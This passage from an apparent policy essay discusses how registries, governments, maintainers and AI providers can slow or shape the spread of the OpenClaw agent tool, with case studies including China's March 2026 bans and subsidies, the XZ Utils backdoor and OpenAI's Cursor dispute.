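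Cloud companies also earn money from popular tools. Fortune (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu as cloud providers that adopted OpenClaw or a version of it within a few weeks. They had little reason to block it unless a government told them to.

Code hosts can make a tool harder to find. GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code in August 2022, when the US imposed sanctions on it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon reposted a copy, and GitHub restored the original the following month. In June 2022 the model host Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on an abusive message board, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. Removal still has some effect because casual users seldom search for a second source, and those who do may find an outdated or infected copy.

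App stores matter less for a tool like OpenClaw, because people install it by typing a command and talk to it through chat apps that Apple and Google approved years ago. Package registries have more influence and can even overrule a package's author. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew left-pad, an 11-line package, from npm, the main JavaScript registry. Software projects around the world that relied on it failed to build, and npm restored it about two hours later without his agreement.

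Checking what people upload is much slower. People created 63% of ClawHub's 65,175 skills in March and April alone. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% had neither a star nor a comment, so there was no visible sign that any user had assessed them critically. Of the readable skills, 85% contained text suggesting that they used sensitive powers such as running commands or handling passwords. Many useful skills need such powers, so this isn't evidence of malice. The results from the registry's three scanners differed for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked.

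At 20 minutes per skill, one person would need about 21,700 hours, or 12 years of full-time work, to review the whole registry. Reviewing only the most downloaded tenth, which accounts for nearly half of all downloads, would take a little over a year. This seems well worth paying for, though the reviewer would have to check a skill again whenever its author changed it. Criminals would also move to less popular skills, where automatic scanning would remain the main protection. Removing a bad skill from the registry doesn't remove it from machines that already have it, unless the harness checks a list of withdrawn skills.

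### China's two responses to OpenClaw

Unlike anyone earlier in the chain, the organisation that installs a tool can block it on its own machines, no matter how many copies exist or which model it uses. China's government relied on this in March 2026. It had no authority over Steinberger, an Austrian who worked for an American company, but it could tell its own employees what to install.

The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some also banned it from personal phones on the company's network. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and the central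 bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance.

In the same days, local governments were offering money to people who built on OpenClaw. Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft measures on March 7, and Wuxi's high-tech zone followed on March 9. Longgang proposed project subsidies of up to 2 million yuan and seed funding of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), while Wuxi proposed subsidies of up to 5 million yuan (Caixin Global, 2026). Many of the offers were for "one-person companies". Wuxi promised such companies up to three years of free office space, and first-time founders in its OpenClaw community up to 120,000 yuan for living costs (Wuxi government, 2026). *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) counted six districts that published draft packages within a week, the largest worth up to 20 million yuan per recipient.

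The two policies mostly concern different people, though they look contradictory. If a bank clerk's agent leaks customer records, a district government can't repair the damage, while a start-up that loses its own files mainly hurts itself. Local officials also compete for companies, and may have feared losing the business to another city if they waited for better security. But a start-up's agent can still put its customers at risk, and they may have no idea that it handles their data.

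There is little evidence of what either policy achieved. OpenClaw still surged in China that month, though the notices weren't meant to stop that. There seems to be no public count of how many state bodies had installed it or how many removed it. An employee could also keep using it on a phone over a mobile connection, perhaps with office documents.

The subsidies are no easier to judge. The offers were drafts, and a maximum grant doesn't show how much a district paid. Even a list of funded companies wouldn't show what the subsidies achieved, because some founders would have built the same product without the money. The best test would be to compare similar districts that did and didn't offer subsidies, a year or two later.

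Longgang also planned "Lobster service zones", where people could get OpenClaw installed for free, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The zones could have improved security if staff turned on approvals and kept the program off the open internet. If staff only got it running, the zones would have added the inexperienced users whom one of OpenClaw's maintainers had warned away.

### Using the delay to prepare

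Control points may slow the spread of a dangerous capability even if they can't stop it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to individuals an adaptation buffer. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should use this time to make society more resilient. Keeping the capability from everyone else indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fell, perhaps starting with monitoring of a few large companies and eventually extending to people's home computers.

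Sastry and colleagues' ideas about computing power could make the buffer more useful. If cloud companies reported very large training runs, governments would know which developers were likely to reach a capability first and could ask them for tests and early warnings. Restrictions on chips might also lengthen the delay, though better algorithms would gradually make the restrictions less effective.

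*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, divides preparation into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. Suppose AI makes it easy to write emails that trick hospital staff into revealing their passwords. Police can deter some attempts by making fraud riskier for the sender. The hospital can require a physical key for every login, so that a stolen password alone is useless. If an attacker gets in anyway, good backups let the hospital restore its records without paying a ransom. Only the first measure depends on influencing the attacker, and the other two work even if she uses an open-weight model.

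A simple example shows how much the delay can help. Suppose a new model finds a serious flaw in software that 2,000 organisations use, and an open-weight model will be able to find it six months later. The software's makers publish a repair after two months. Every two months after that, half of the organisations that are still vulnerable install it. When the open-weight model arrives, 500 are still vulnerable. With a ten-month delay, only 125 would be. If organisations installed repairs twice as fast, a six-month delay would also leave 125. Helping small organisations to update automatically could therefore do as much good as four more months of delay, without denying anyone a model.

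The main objection is that real delays may be too short for defenders to prepare. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months, but a hospital may keep a scanner running on old software for more than ten years, and a government can't build vaccine factories in six months. The useful part of the delay is even shorter, because preparation starts only when somebody recognises the danger. If the developer's tests miss a capability, or the company doesn't disclose it, defenders may learn of it from the first attack. A thief who copied a model's parameters would end the delay at once.

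Preparation can also cost more than it saves. Replacing every old scanner, for example, would take money from treating patients. Some harms, such as fake nudes, have no good defence. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI development and access.

These objections are much stronger for biology than for computer security. A software company can publish a repair in days and send it to millions of machines, so even four months is useful. It would be reckless to wait until a model passes a dangerous threshold to start preparing for a new disease. Governments would do better to pay now for measures that are useful whether or not AI makes attacks easier, such as screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early, since natural diseases justify part of the cost.

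### XZ Utils and the unpaid maintainer

Restrictions and defences both depend on somebody looking after the software. For XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux, that was mainly Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following year, strangers complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to somebody else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded them that this was "an unpaid hobby project". The complaints were probably part of a plot to gain control of the project. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan the power to change the code and publish releases.

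In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of XZ Utils containing a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ Utils, so the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on them without a password. Jia Tan hid most of it in files that looked like test data. The instruction that activated it was in the package that people download but not in the public source code, where other programmers were more likely to look.

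Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He published his findings on March 29. By then the bad versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux, whose distributors quickly went back to older versions. If Freund had ignored the delay, the backdoor might well have reached a great many servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

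New duties for Collin wouldn't have prevented this. He had done nothing malicious, and the threat of liability would have given him another reason to hand the project to the stranger who was offering to help. Checking contributors' identities might have deterred an amateur, but someone who can spend more than two years winning a volunteer's trust can probably also get convincing fake identity documents.

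Paid help for maintainers looks better, but a fund that offered XZ Utils money for a second maintainer in 2023 would probably have paid the attacker, Jia Tan, who was already filling that role. The money would have been more useful if it had given Collin some rest or hired an outside reviewer independent of Jia Tan. Even a good reviewer might have missed code disguised as test data. An automatic comparison of the download package with the public source would have shown the extra instruction, although somebody would still have had to notice it among harmless differences. Building releases directly from the public source by default would have left the instruction out.

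An earlier case also supports funding. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a large share of the Web's secure servers. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies then paid for full-time developers, though they could have afforded to do so earlier.

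Paying for a specific improvement also avoids the problem with making volunteers liable. In Lena's case, a public fund could pay her to change the safety setting for less than a twentieth of what her users would save in the first year. Funding without conditions may achieve less, since OpenClaw's paid engineers still left the sandbox off by default in version 2.0. A sponsor could fund the work on condition that the sandbox is turned on by default, and Wuxi or Longgang could have done the same with their grants.

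Helping developers works when they want their software to be safe but lack the time or skill. It would have been useless with DeepNude, which caused harm by doing what its author designed it to do. It is still worth trying to get hosts and payment companies to drop such a tool, even though copies survive.

### The cost of letting large firms decide

A company that can block a dangerous user can also block a competitor. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell their own agents or coding tools, so their rules for other people's harnesses affect their own sales. Even a rule with an honest purpose can give the company's product an advantage. Anthropic had a believable reason to charge more for OpenClaw, but it kept its own Claude Code in the flat-rate plans.

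The dispute over Cursor, a popular coding tool, shows how a company can have mixed reasons for cutting off access to its models. After Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying it with models on November 12. OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it needed to know how customers would use its coming Astra model. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon, although programmers could still use supported models in Cursor through their own accounts. OpenAI extended the deadline and then reversed its decision. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that a new agreement in December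 put stronger protections on how Cursor, renamed Grok Build, could use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

SpaceX had a contract, 76 days' notice and enough bargaining power to get a new deal. Steinberger, with one of the most popular programs on GitHub, got an extra week. The Google customer in the forum thread got no warning and no second chance. Someone who has just released her first harness would probably be treated like that customer, so a rule that only inconveniences a large company can end her project.

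Competition gives a lone developer some protection against being refused by a provider, as OpenAI showed when it welcomed Anthropic's unhappy subscribers. Open-weight models protect her more, since nobody can withdraw a model she has already downloaded, but they protect an attacker in the same way. A provider's refusal prevents harm only if the person refused has no good alternative, which is also when an unjustified refusal most harms an honest developer.

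Suppose 10,000 developers apply for access to a powerful model and 10 of them intend serious harm. A check that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 2% of the others will turn away about 200 honest people, or 96% of everyone it rejects. Those wrongful rejections are justified if the 8 could help cause an epidemic and can't get a similar model elsewhere. But the check prevents little harm if they can download something nearly as good the same evening. A strict check therefore makes sense for the few capabilities that are both extremely dangerous and still scarce, and the provider should relax it when they stop being scarce.

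Governments could also limit how providers use their power without taking it away. A provider that suspects an attack has to suspend the account immediately, but someone outside the team that made the decision could hear an appeal within days. If the only problem is that a harness uses too much computing, the provider can slow its requests and give the developer a month to fix it.
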